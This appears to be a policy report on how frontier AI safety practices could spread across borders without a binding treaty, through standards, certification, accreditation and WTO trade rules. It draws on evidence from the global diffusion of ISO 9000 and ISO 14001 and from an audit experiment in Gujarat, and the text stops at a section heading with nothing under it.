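# How frontier AI safety practices spread across borders without binding treaties

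## What do standards, conformity assessment and mutual recognition do?

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models and offer them to users in many countries. Many of these companies test their models for dangerous abilities and guard the model files against theft. They also publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they assess severe risks and what they do when a model reaches specified levels of capability. No treaty requires any of this, but some governments have begun to require parts of it, each in its own way. A developer that has satisfied one government cannot assume that another will accept the same evidence.

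Governments and industries have used standards, conformity assessment and mutual recognition for decades with products such as medical devices and electrical goods, and these tools are the natural ones to try on AI. A standard is an agreed written description of how to do, make or measure something. Conformity assessment means showing that a product or organisation meets stated requirements, through testing, inspection, audit or certification. Under mutual recognition, two jurisdictions accept assessments made in each other's territory, though their rules may differ. These tools can work without a treaty on the practice itself. For example, factories in two countries with no common law on quality control can follow the same quality standard and hold the same kind of certificate.

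### The practices that would have to travel

For frontier AI, the practices at issue are these:

- Capability evaluations: tests of what a model can do, especially something dangerous such as helping to make a biological weapon, under stated conditions. The result depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out the model's full ability.
- Risk thresholds: levels of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which a developer must add protections or hold back a release.
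- Safeguard tests: attempts to get past a model's protections, for instance by coaxing it into answering a request that its developer trained it to refuse.
- Model security: protection of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, against theft or tampering.
- Incident reports: notices to an authority, or to other developers, that something has gone wrong.
- The management process around all of these: who decides on a release, on what evidence, who can overrule them, and what records they keep.

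Proposals to standardise parts of this list already exist. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed agreements, cites work on international standards for terminology, evaluations and risk management. Shared terminology matters because two governments that define "AI system" or "severe risk" differently will regulate different things under the same name. *Position* (2026), which argues for shared technical protocols, warns that one system could then count as low risk in one jurisdiction and high risk in another, and that its developer would pay for the same assessment twice.

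### One requirement, from the law to a foreign authority

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to be robust, which roughly means that they keep working properly despite errors and attacks. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that the Act's obligations describe outcomes and processes rather than designs. Someone therefore has to specify what "robust" means in practice before engineers can build to it.

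ISO and IEC, the two largest international standards bodies for industry, define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules or guidelines for common and repeated use. In the EU, the European Commission starts the work with a formal request that lists the legal provisions needing support and sets target dates. A joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC then drafts the text, and the national standards bodies comment and vote on it. Once the Commission cites the finished text in the EU's Official Journal, the text has the status of a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the EU's AI Act that it covers.

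Kuch and Kirmes, in *AI Certification*, describe the Act's two routes for checking that high-risk systems comply. On one, the provider declares its own compliance. On the other, a notified body, which is an independent assessor designated by a government, audits the provider's quality management and inspects the system's technical documents. Where the Act requires a notified body, the provider may put the CE mark on its system only after a positive assessment.

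The next step is accreditation, an authoritative body's finding that an assessor is competent and impartial. Kuch and Kirmes work for DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body. A regulator in another country has usually never heard of the laboratory whose report it receives, but it may well know the accreditor, or know that the accreditor follows the same international rules as its own national accreditor. Networks of accreditors exist to provide that familiarity. Finally, the foreign regulator decides whether to accept the report in place of a domestic test.

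Kuch and Kirmes find that standards bodies had not agreed on a threshold above which a model counts as robust, or on a procedure for measuring robustness. Two competent laboratories could therefore test the same model and disagree without either having made a mistake. Accreditation cannot solve this problem, because an accreditor confirms that a laboratory follows a procedure properly, and there was no common procedure to follow. Capability evaluations have the same problem if two testers elicit a model's abilities in different ways.

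Standards can spread through pressure from buyers as well as through law. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi) describes industries in which a few dominant buyers demand certificates and so change how their suppliers behave. The paper argues that this will probably work less well for AI, because developers sell general-purpose models into so many sectors that no group of buyers has as much influence over them. It also distinguishes standards that make things compatible from standards that limit harm to others. Companies readily adopt compatibility standards, since a railway gauge, for example, is useless unless the neighbours share it. Standards that limit harm, which include most frontier safety practices, usually need a push from regulators, customers or concern for reputation. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) argues that market pressure is also too weak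 to spread standards for fundamental research and other work far from any sale. For example, if a developer uses a dangerous model only inside the company, the model has no customers who could demand a certificate.

### Rules about the process and rules about the result

Cihon distinguishes product specifications from process specifications. A product standard for a frontier model might require that, in a specified test with specified elicitation, the model not raise a novice's success at a weapons-related task above a set level. A process standard might require the developer to decide in advance which dangers to test for, name the person who signs off the results, and repeat the tests after a major change. Management-system standards are process standards for a whole organisation; ISO/IEC 42001 is the one for AI.

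Process standards are easier to write when nobody yet agrees on how to measure the product, which is why Kuch and Kirmes put so much weight on them. They argue that assessors have to work indirectly with complex models such as deep neural networks, and that certified management systems are "the only trust anchor available". A good management system, they reason, monitors a model's inputs, outputs and operating conditions, and so contains the effects of behaviour that nobody can fully predict. That seems right for a hospital that runs one model for one purpose, but it is less convincing for a developer whose model goes out to millions of users at once, or whose weights anyone can download. A company can also follow its own process faithfully and still release a dangerous model if it set its thresholds too high.

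Roberts and Ziosi reach a related conclusion from interviews with 50 experts on AI standards. They recommend that traditional standards bodies limit themselves to settled, "trailing-edge" questions and form formal partnerships with newer, faster institutions, which would write the detailed test specifications. Their case study was fairness in language models rather than weapons or loss of control, so the advice applies to frontier safety only by analogy. But rapid technical change, one of the obstacles their interviewees named, is at least as fast in frontier safety.

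### Who does the checking

A product's maker (first party), its buyer or user (second party), or an independent body (third party) can assess it, but only a third party can certify it. A developer that runs its own capability evaluations and publishes the results is doing first-party assessment, while a bank that tries to break a model's safeguards before buying access is doing second-party assessment.

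Testing and certification also differ. A test yields a result, such as that a model completed 40 per cent of the tasks. Certification is a third party's written statement that a product or organisation meets a standard, and the certifier may draw on tests, inspections and audits. A test result with no agreed pass mark cannot support such a statement on its own. Kuch and Kirmes distinguish the tests that developers run while building a system from tests for conformity assessment, which need standardised and validated methods so that another laboratory could repeat the work and get a comparable result.

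The table lists the main forms of assessment that Kuch and Kirmes assign to parts of an AI system, with the international standard that governs each. The last column is this report's extension of their scheme to frontier practices, which they do not discuss.

| What the assessor examines | Form of assessment | Frontier practice it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | Audit (ISO/IEC 17021-1) | Management process, incident reporting |
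| The model | Testing (ISO/IEC 17025), inspection (17020), validation of claims (17029) | Capability evaluations, safeguard tests |
| Software and hardware | Inspection (17020), testing (17025) | Part of model security |
| The whole system | Product certification (17065), with later surveillance | Several practices together |

The table has no separate row for risk thresholds because how much risk to tolerate is a political choice that laboratory measurements cannot settle. Once a threshold is set, an auditor can confirm that a developer kept to it.

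### Harmonisation, equivalence and mutual recognition

Suppose two governments both worry about models that help people make biological weapons. One requires a trial with human novices and the other an automated test. They could harmonise by replacing both rules with the same international standard. Or one could find the other's rule equivalent, which means it keeps its own rule but lets developers follow the foreign one instead because it judges that the foreign rule achieves the same result. Mutual recognition applies to assessments, so the rules can stay as they are. Each government accepts test reports or certificates from assessors in the other country, who often test against the importing country's rule.

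Aik Hoe Lim's *Trade Rules for Industry 4.0* (2021), a chapter on trade law and new technology, describes equivalence as attractive because it spares companies a second set of requirements and lets each government keep its preferred policy. Mutual recognition agreements cover specific results in specific sectors and can take much time and money, and there is little evidence of how well they work in practice. Lim notes that governments dislike being told which certificates to accept, especially those from bodies they do not know. About half of the trade concerns that governments raised in the relevant committee of the World Trade Organization (WTO) over the decade before Lim wrote were about conformity assessment.

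### What "without binding treaties" means

In this report, "without binding treaties" means that no treaty sets AI safety duties for frontier developers, though a binding treaty on AI does exist. The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024, and ten parties, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, had signed it by late September (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024, *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*). According to the ITU's *AI for Good* impact report, the convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law across the life of AI systems. The convention contains no capability tests or thresholds for frontier models.

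Standards and mutual recognition often rest on trade treaties, above all the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement). It binds governments, not companies, and is meant to stop product rules from becoming needless obstacles to trade. It distinguishes mandatory technical regulations from voluntary standards and covers the procedures for checking compliance with either.

Members have a fairly strong duty to use international standards. Where a relevant standard exists or is nearly complete, they must use it as a basis for their technical regulations, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A regulation that is made for one of the aims named in the text, such as safety or national security, and follows an international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though this presumption can be rebutted. Members should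 also base their rules on performance rather than design wherever appropriate.

The WTO's TBT Agreement does not define "international standard", however. In 2000 the WTO's TBT committee adopted six principles for developing one, including openness and consensus. In a dispute over Australia's plain packaging for tobacco, as da Fonseca Azevedo recounts, a WTO panel declined to treat guidelines adopted under the World Health Organization's tobacco convention as an international standard, because they did not meet every part of the TBT Agreement's definition of a standard. Governments that agree on a guide to testing frontier models could meet the same objection. They would face another if their group were closed to some WTO members, since the agreement defines an international body as one open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members.

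The duty to accept foreign assessments is weaker. Members must accept the results of other members' procedures "whenever possible", even where the procedures differ, but only if they are satisfied that those procedures give assurance equivalent to their own. They must take accreditation into account as a sign of competence. Kuch and Kirmes write that accreditation ensures that other WTO members can recognise an assessor's results as equivalent, but this overstates the text, because the importing government still decides for itself. Members need only give "positive consideration" to accepting other members' rules as equivalent, and the agreement only encourages them to negotiate mutual recognition.

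Governments already raise AI rules in the WTO's Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) Committee. The EU notified its draft AI Act in November 2021. In March 2022, China objected to the draft's broad definition of an AI system and to regulators' access to source code, and the EU defended both. The committee's meeting of 10–13 November 2026 had 79 trade concerns on its agenda, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026). How far the TBT Agreement reaches frontier models is less clear, because it covers goods and excludes services. A robot with a model inside is a good, but access to a model over the internet looks more like a service, which would fall under the WTO's separate services agreement (GATS). Marta Soprana's *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) examines the AI Act's bans on certain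 AI systems under both agreements and finds potential for conflict with each.

### The exception for national security

The preamble of the TBT Agreement recognises that no country should be prevented from protecting its essential security interests. The operative articles contain no general security exception, but they do allow for security in specific places. National security counts as a legitimate aim of regulation, but a rule that serves it must still restrict trade no more than necessary. It can also justify departing from international guides on conformity assessment. In an urgent case, a government may skip the usual notice and comment period if it notifies the other members as soon as it adopts the rule and hears their comments afterwards.

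A government also does not have to share information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. This last provision may matter most for frontier AI, because the capability evaluations that governments care about most concern biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the questions and methods in those tests can themselves be sensitive. A government may therefore lawfully withhold the details another government would need to judge whether the two countries' tests are equivalent.

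## How did management-system standards spread around the world?

The best-known management-system standards are ISO 9001, for quality, and ISO 14001, for the environment. ISO 9001 belongs to the ISO 9000 family, and most researchers call it by the family's name. To obtain a certificate, a company writes down how it runs its processes, and an accredited auditor checks the documents and whether the company follows them. Both are process standards. ISO 14001 requires a company to commit to obeying the applicable law but sets no pollution limits of its own.

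Most companies had no legal duty to get ISO 9000 or ISO 14001 certification. ISO 9000 certification cost about $187,000 on average in 1996 and took from nine months to over two years, according to Guler, Guillén and Macpherson (2002), in *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices*. The number of ISO 9000 certificates worldwide still rose from 46,571 in September 1993 to 271,847 in December 1998. Over that period, the share held by Britain, whose national standard BS 5750 was the starting point for ISO 9000, fell from 60 to 22 per cent, while China went from 35 certificates to 8,245. ISO 14001 came out in 1996, and by the end of 2009 more than 220,000 facilities in over 150 countries had a certificate, according to Berliner and Prakash (2013), in *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance*.

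Researchers have mostly studied this spread by comparing annual counts of each country's certificates and testing which features of a country are associated with more certificates the following year. They have found evidence for five channels, and it is much stronger for some than for others.

### Demands from foreign customers

In the usual account, European firms sought ISO 9000 certificates first and then required them of their suppliers abroad, and other firms in the suppliers' countries followed. Corbett (2006), in *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains*, tested this account on a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries. Corbett broke the account into four conditions that would all have to hold, and the results were consistent with certification having spread partly from buyers to their suppliers.

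Guler and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 85 countries between 1993 and 1998. They gave each country a score for its exposure to certified trading partners:

exposure of country *i* = sum over all partners *j* of (certificates in *j* the year before) × (*j*'s share of *i*'s trade)²

Squaring the share gives extra weight to a dominant trading partner. A country that does all its trade with one partner holding 10,000 certificates scores 10,000, while a country that splits its trade equally between two such partners scores 5,000. The researchers then used a regression for count data to compare each country with itself over time, controlling for income and workforce size. Their coefficients imply that a 10 per cent higher score went with about 7 per cent more certificates, the largest effect they found for a 10 per cent change.

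The evidence for ISO 14001 is more mixed. In 1999 Ford, General Motors and Chrysler asked all their suppliers to adopt the standard. According to Delmas and Montiel's *The Diffusion of Voluntary International Management Standards* (2008), Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski found in 2006 that trade ties to countries with many certificates predicted adoption. But Delmas and Montiel's own study, limited to chemical companies in 113 countries from 2000 to 2003, found no significant effect of trade ties. *A Spatiotemporal Analysis of the Global Diffusion of ISO 9000* (2007), by Albuquerque, Bronnenberg and Corbett, covers 56 countries over nine years. It attributes the spread of ISO 9000 mainly to geography and trade, and the spread of ISO 14001 mainly to geography and cultural similarity.

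### Foreign investors

A multinational company that opens a plant abroad tends to bring its own procedures and to prefer local suppliers who follow them. Guler and colleagues found that a 10 per cent larger stock of foreign investment, relative to the economy, was associated with about 3.6 per cent more ISO 9000 certificates.

Later studies of ISO 14001 found that more foreign investment did not always go with more certificates. Prakash and Potoski argued in 2007 that the source of the investment matters more than the amount, and that a country gains certificates if its investors come from places where many firms already hold them. Berliner and Prakash also measure how common certificates are in investors' home countries, and in their data the total amount of foreign investment had no significant effect. Among chemical companies, Delmas and Montiel found that more foreign investment went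 with fewer certificates. They suggest that countries with high foreign investment relative to their economies are generally poorer, and that multinationals did not press hard enough for certification there.

Timing may explain some of the conflict. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2011), in *An Institutional Perspective on the Diffusion of International Management System Standards*, followed 139 countries from 1996 to 2006 and split the period at the end of 2000, when half of the UN's member states had at least one certificate. Foreign investment was associated with more certificates before that point but had no significant effect after it. Perhaps multinationals matter most in bringing a standard into a country, and local consultants and auditors then take over selling it.

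### Imitation of competitors

Firms also copy rivals, to learn from them or to avoid losing customers to them. Guler and colleagues tested this by measuring how similar two countries were in the types of product they exported and imported, whether or not they traded with each other. A 10 per cent rise in exposure to certified competitors was associated with only about 1.4 per cent more certificates. For ISO 14001, Delmas and Montes-Sancho found that imitation grew stronger as the standard matured. Its coefficient rose from 0.38 in the early years to 0.62 later, while the coefficient for direct trade ties fell from 0.30 to 0.17. This would make sense if firms first sought certificates to win particular customers and later because any serious exporter needed one.

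In the chemical industry, trade associations seem to have done more than rivalry to spread ISO 14001. Chemical companies set up a safety programme called Responsible Care in Canada in 1985, and later in other countries, partly to head off regulation after the Bhopal disaster. Where the national association made the programme a condition of membership, Delmas and Montiel found 3.23 times as many ISO 14001 certificates among chemical facilities, other things being equal. Each further year of the programme was associated with 8 per cent more. The programme seems to have prepared companies for ISO 14001, although critics had suspected that a lenient industry code would crowd out a stricter standard. Delmas and Montiel acknowledge that some of the same pressures may have produced both the programme and the certificates.

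### Pressure from governments, and resistance from lawyers

Governments helped spread ISO 9000, although it was called a voluntary standard. The first push came from the energy, defence and telecommunications equipment industries, where the state is often the customer, the producer or both. The European Community made ISO 9000 part of its plan for the single market, and some of its directives required companies to register a quality system. In the mid-1990s NASA and the US Departments of Defense and Energy decided to accept ISO 9000 certificates from their suppliers.

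Guler and colleagues found that 10 per cent higher government spending, as a share of the economy, was associated with about 4.5 per cent more certificates. Spending is a crude measure of government pressure because it includes schools and hospitals. Delmas and Montes-Sancho, who used better measures for ISO 14001, found that countries whose governments were more committed to environmental protection, judged partly by the treaties they had ratified, had more certificates up to 2000 but not afterwards. Countries on the committee that drafted the standard had nearly twice as many certificates as others in both periods. They may have understood the standard better, or shaped it to suit their own firms. The European Commission also ran its own environmental scheme, EMAS, and kept the right to make it compulsory, which gave companies a reason to act before they had to.

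The legal system in the United States discouraged firms from adopting ISO 14001. Environmental audits can uncover violations, and companies feared that regulators would use the findings against them. In a survey of American firms certified before 1999, 62 per cent said that uncertainty about how regulators would use audit information was an obstacle, and 60 per cent said the same of possible penalties for voluntary disclosure. Delmas and Montes-Sancho found that countries with more environmental law firms per head had fewer certificates in the early years, though this effect later disappeared. In 2006 American facilities held only 4 per cent of the world's ISO 14001 certificates.

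### Signals from countries with weak regulators

Foreign buyers can rarely see how a factory treats its waste, so they may judge the factory by its country's reputation. A clean factory in a country where polluters bribe inspectors therefore has a reason to pay for certification that sets it apart. A factory in a well-run country has less need for certification because buyers already trust its regulator.

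Berliner and Prakash tested this on 129 countries from 1997 to 2009, using corruption as a stand-in for weak enforcement. For a hypothetical country about as corrupt as Nigeria or Paraguay but otherwise average, their model predicted 3.27 more certificates when exports to certified markets rose from one standard deviation below the average to one above. The same change in investment from certified home countries predicted 1.69 more. These increases are small compared with the mean of 735 certificates, but the median was only 18. The export effect faded out at about the corruption level of Botswana or Slovenia, and the investment effect at about that of Brazil or Ghana.

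Berliner and Prakash found fewer certificates in corrupt countries overall, which is evidence against the idea that certificates are simply easier to get where officials are corrupt. Only firms linked to markets that valued the certificate responded as signalling predicts. The separate effects of exports and investment are less clear. When the main model includes both interactions, the one for exports is only marginally significant, and in an alternative model the one for investment loses its significance.

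### Where the studies disagree, and what certificate counts cannot show

| Study | Standard and sample | Ties to certified customers | Foreign investment | Imitation of competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guler and colleagues | ISO 9000, 85 countries, 1993–98 | More certificates | More certificates | More certificates |
| Delmas and Montiel | ISO 14001, chemical industry, 113 countries, 2000–03 | No significant effect | Fewer certificates | No significant effect |
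| Delmas and Montes-Sancho | ISO 14001, 139 countries, 1996–2006 | More, but weaker after 2000 | More until 2000 only | More, and stronger after 2000 |
| Berliner and Prakash | ISO 14001, 129 countries, 1997–2009 | More, except where corruption is low | More, but only from certified home countries into corrupt ones | Not tested |

The findings conflict most sharply on trade in the chemical industry. Delmas and Montiel suggest that results from studies of all industries together may reflect a few industries, such as car making, in which buyers have unusual power over suppliers. Their own study covers only four years and measures trade by exports alone, so it may have missed a modest effect. But if they are right, the customer channel depends on how an industry is organised, which matters when applying it to a new industry.

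The results also depend on the statistical model. When Guler and colleagues repeated their analysis with ordinary linear regression, the effects of trade ties and foreign investment remained statistically significant, but those of government spending and imitation did not. They attribute this to the method, which is poorly suited to count data. Even so, the first two effects deserve more confidence.

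The data have other limits. National totals do not show which firms obtained certificates, why they did so, or whether certified firms behave any better. Nobody knows how many facilities in each country could have obtained a certificate, so researchers use the size of the economy instead. Detailed counts for ISO 9000 begin only in the early 1990s, after Britain's early surge. Guler and colleagues acknowledge that trade ties can spread certification through customer demand, shared norms or imitation, and that the three are hard to separate, which makes Corbett's survey of individual firms valuable.

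Certification may cause trade and investment as well as result from them. Clougherty and Grajek, in *The Impact of ISO 9000 Diffusion on Trade and FDI*, studied the years 1995 to 2002 and found that certificates increased developing countries' exports and the foreign investment they received. Most diffusion studies use the previous year's trade and investment figures, which reduces the problem of reverse causation but doesn't remove it. *International Standards and International Trade* adds that countries with many ISO 9000 certificates gained most from the standard, while the cost of complying made it a trade barrier for countries with few.

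### Could the same channels carry frontier AI safety practices?

Cihon argued in 2019 that standards could spread safety practices among AI developers much as they had spread environmental ones. One of Cihon's main examples of companies paying to limit harm to others was ISO 14001, an environmental management standard with more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries by 2017. Cihon expected governments and multinationals to demand AI standards from their contractors, and companies to adopt them to protect themselves in lawsuits and lower their insurance premiums. A developer's public commitment to a standard would also give its rivals some information about its precautions, which would build trust between them.

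None of the diffusion studies covers AI, so any comparison has to start from who buys frontier models and who suffers if they cause harm. There are so few frontier developers that a demand shared by many businesses and governments would reach them all quickly. A bank that runs its customer service on a frontier model, for example, has good reason to ask about security and some safeguard tests, because it loses money and customers if the model leaks account details or obeys instructions that a fraudster has hidden in an email. But if the same model helps a stranger grow a dangerous pathogen, the bank suffers no more than anyone else. A strict risk threshold could even leave the bank worse off, because a developer that holds back a model deprives its customers of a better product.

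Buyers may ask suppliers for certificates even when they do not bear the harm themselves. Carmakers, for example, were not the ones harmed by pollution from their suppliers' factories. Berliner and Prakash argue that companies in this position ask for certificates because campaigners, consumers and investors may blame them for a supplier's pollution. Campaigners would find it harder to hold a bank responsible for how its AI supplier tests models for biological weapons capabilities. Factory pollution is often visible and goes on for years, whereas the harms that capability evaluations address are rare, and a customer who uses the model for something else has no obvious part in them.

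Governments come closer to bearing the harm, since they have to deal with an epidemic or an attack on the power grid. They also know how to put standards into contracts. Cihon writes that a project manager at the US Department of Defense can cite a standard in the request for proposals, include it in the contract and use it to judge the contractor's compliance. But the manager may also leave it out. The office that buys a model for paperwork is rarely responsible for dealing with epidemics, and a defence ministry may want the abilities that a safety practice would restrict.

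A single determined buyer could still do a lot of good, because a management-system certificate covers how an organisation works and not just the goods it sells to that buyer. The benefit would depend heavily on which parts of the organisation the certificate covered. Companies obtain ISO 14001 certificates facility by facility, and a developer could similarly certify the unit that serves business customers but not the group that trains its next model. Cihon already thought market pressure was too weak for that kind of research, which is far from any sale.

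The investment channel does less to spread frontier AI safety practices. A carmaker that opens a factory abroad brings its production methods with it, but a frontier developer that opens a sales office abroad sells access to a model that its staff have already trained, tested and approved elsewhere. Customers there benefit from any precautions the developer took, but local firms learn little about how to take them. Investment also gives a developer no leverage over a rival in another country.

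A handful of AI companies that watch each other closely could adopt each other's safety practices very quickly, but they could also copy each other in dropping them. The diffusion studies mostly record firms copying a rival's decision to adopt, because they cover years in which certificates multiplied. If one developer drops an expensive test and loses no customers, the fear of falling behind gives the others a reason to drop it too. The chemical industry's experience suggests that an association could partly prevent this by making the practice a condition of membership, provided that companies value their membership enough to keep it.

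The signalling studies suggest that developers would be most interested in certificates when foreign buyers distrust their home regulators. A certificate helps such a developer only if an audit can resolve the buyer's concern. An auditor can check whether the developer follows its own testing procedure, but a management-system audit can't establish whether the developer's government could force it to hand over customers' data. Developers in countries without trusted auditors would also face the kind of trade barrier that ISO 9000 created for countries with few certificates.

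Cihon's claim about reach holds up well, since process standards spread to most of the world without a treaty on quality or pollution. The evidence gives less support to the hope that markets would spread practices that protect the public. ISO 14001 is a closer precedent for those practices than ISO 9001, because the benefits of ISO 9001 go largely to the buyer. ISO 14001 relied on committed governments in its early years. Cihon accepts part of this, agreeing with Roberts and Ziosi that outside pressure is needed and adding that ISO 14001 has not solved the larger environmental problems. Security and reliability practices are therefore the most likely to spread through markets, because customers want them for themselves. Capability evaluations for weapons risks, and thresholds that could delay a release, would probably need a government to require them by law or as a condition of its own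 contracts.

Cihon expected a standard to protect companies in court, but in the early years of ISO 14001 many American companies feared that an audit would give regulators evidence against them. A developer that records finding dangerous abilities in its tests creates the same kind of evidence. By 2001, lawyers had become less of a deterrent to adopting ISO 14001, possibly because the feared cases did not come. Frontier developers have no such history to reassure them, so a government that wants them to test candidly may first have to settle how courts and regulators can use the results.

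## Does certification change what firms do?

ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 certificates reached most of the world within two decades, but a company can hold a certificate and work much as it did before. It is hard to measure how often this happens because companies choose whether to seek certification. If certified factories break pollution rules less often than others, certification may have improved them, or factories that were already well run may find it easier to get a certificate. This selection bias can also hide a real benefit. If factories in trouble with regulators seek certificates to repair their reputations, certified factories may look no better than the rest even though certification has helped them.

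### Pollution rules at American factories

Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), studied 3,709 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Of these, 151 held an ISO 14001 certificate by December 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as out of compliance with clean-air rules. Certified facilities averaged 11.4 per cent and the others 12.5 per cent.

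To deal with selection bias, Potoski and Prakash first estimated how likely each facility was to seek a certificate, given its size, emissions, past violations, inspections and surroundings. They then estimated certification's effect on compliance, correcting for unmeasured traits that might influence both. After this correction, certification was associated with a reduction of more than seven percentage points in the share of time facilities spent out of compliance, or about 25 days a year.

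Most of that effect comes from the statistical model, which implies that the certified facilities would otherwise have had worse records than the rest. This is plausible, since facilities with middling records were more likely to seek certificates than those that always or never complied. But the model works best with a factor that influences certification and doesn't affect compliance in any other way. Potoski and Prakash used the amount a facility emitted, arguing that American clean-air rules mostly prescribe equipment and reporting, not quantities. However, a facility that emits more may also have more equipment to maintain, and so more ways to break the rules. The result held when they relaxed this assumption, but the correction then depended entirely on an assumption about how the unmeasured traits are distributed. They also counted a facility as certified if it joined at any time up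 to the end of 2001, so some of the months they examined may have come before it was certified.

The 2005 paper did not test whether certified facilities emitted less, but Prakash and Potoski concluded in their 2006 book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, that on average they did. Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, list several studies that found an effect on environmental performance and several that found none. They suggest that the effect may depend on how much a facility pollutes to begin with. Heavy polluters may seek certificates to calm the public and attract fewer inspections, in which case certification might do little to reduce their pollution. Potoski and Prakash found a slightly larger effect on compliance in their full sample than among facilities with perfect past records, which suggests that certification does more for facilities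 with worse records, but the difference is too small to settle the question.

Potoski and Prakash believe that outside audits help explain why ISO 14001 worked. Regulators and plant managers told them that the audits discouraged companies from neglecting the standard, though they had no direct evidence of this. They also cite a 2000 study in which Andrew King and Michael Lenox found no sign that Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme, had reduced its members' emissions.

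### Growth and survival at Californian companies

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, dealt with selection bias by matching. They used the recorded characteristics of companies in California to estimate how likely each was to adopt ISO 9001, then compared adopters with similar companies that had not adopted it. Only about 0.6 per cent of companies adopted it each year, which left plenty of potential matches. In the final sample of nearly 1,000 companies, adopters were far less likely to go out of business in later years. Among surviving companies, adopters' sales, employment and payrolls grew faster.

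Matching can only remove differences that researchers have recorded. A supplier might seek certification because a large customer has made it a condition of a contract, and customers' demands were one of the main reasons ISO 9000 spread. The supplier would then grow because of the contract, whether or not its work improved. A company close to failure is also unlikely to spend heavily on certification, which could make certified companies look safer than they are.

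Even if ISO 9001 caused all of the extra growth, the benefit went to the companies and their workers. The comparable result for frontier AI would be that certified developers win more business. That would encourage developers to seek certification, but it would not show whether their models had become safer.

### Certificates without the practice

Ferron Vilchez (2016) cites several critics, including Boiral (2007) and Aravind and Christmann (2011), who argue that some companies adopted ISO 14001 only symbolically. Boiral examined certified organisations in Canada and found that many had adopted the standard ceremonially, with little connection to daily work. An organisation can write the manual, train staff to answer an auditor's questions and put its records in order before each visit without changing how it operates.

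Aravind and Christmann compared the environmental performance of certified and uncertified facilities, and measured how thoroughly the certified ones followed the standard. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly. Facilities that followed the standard closely performed better than uncertified ones, while those that followed it loosely did not. The standard may not have caused this difference, since managers who take it seriously may have taken pollution seriously anyway. Both kinds of certified facility hold the same certificate, so outsiders cannot tell them apart. A foreign regulator that accepts the certificate in place of its own inspection has the same difficulty, and is less likely to hear from local people which factories are clean.

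An auditor is supposed to refuse or withdraw the certificate in such cases. But the audited company usually chooses the auditor and pays the fee, so a strict auditor risks losing clients to a lenient one.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the required work at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

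Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the state's pollution regulator. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old rules and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
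- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks, and did not announce their visits.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

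Plants were assigned to the new system at random, so the two groups should not have differed much in other ways. Random assignment handles selection bias much better than statistical correction or matching.

The researchers also sent the engineering colleges to some of the plants still audited under the old rules, to check how honest those audits were. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the colleges' readings were above it. Auditors reported 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, while the colleges found only 19 per cent in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

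Under the new system, such false readings fell by about 80 per cent, but auditors still reported 39 per cent of particle readings as just below the limit, while the colleges found 14 per cent in that range. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

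About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. Part of the gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

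The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When pollution was more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases. It did so in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore risked little if an auditor reported its pollution accurately.

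Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each part. There is some evidence that the bonuses mattered, because the pollution that auditors reported fell through the first year, then rose sharply when the bonuses began. Repeat readings may have helped too. Auditors working under the old rules had not expected any checks, but audit firms reported more accurately after one of their plants was checked. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors and the people checking them might eventually collude. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300.

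### PIP and the limits of an assessor's duties

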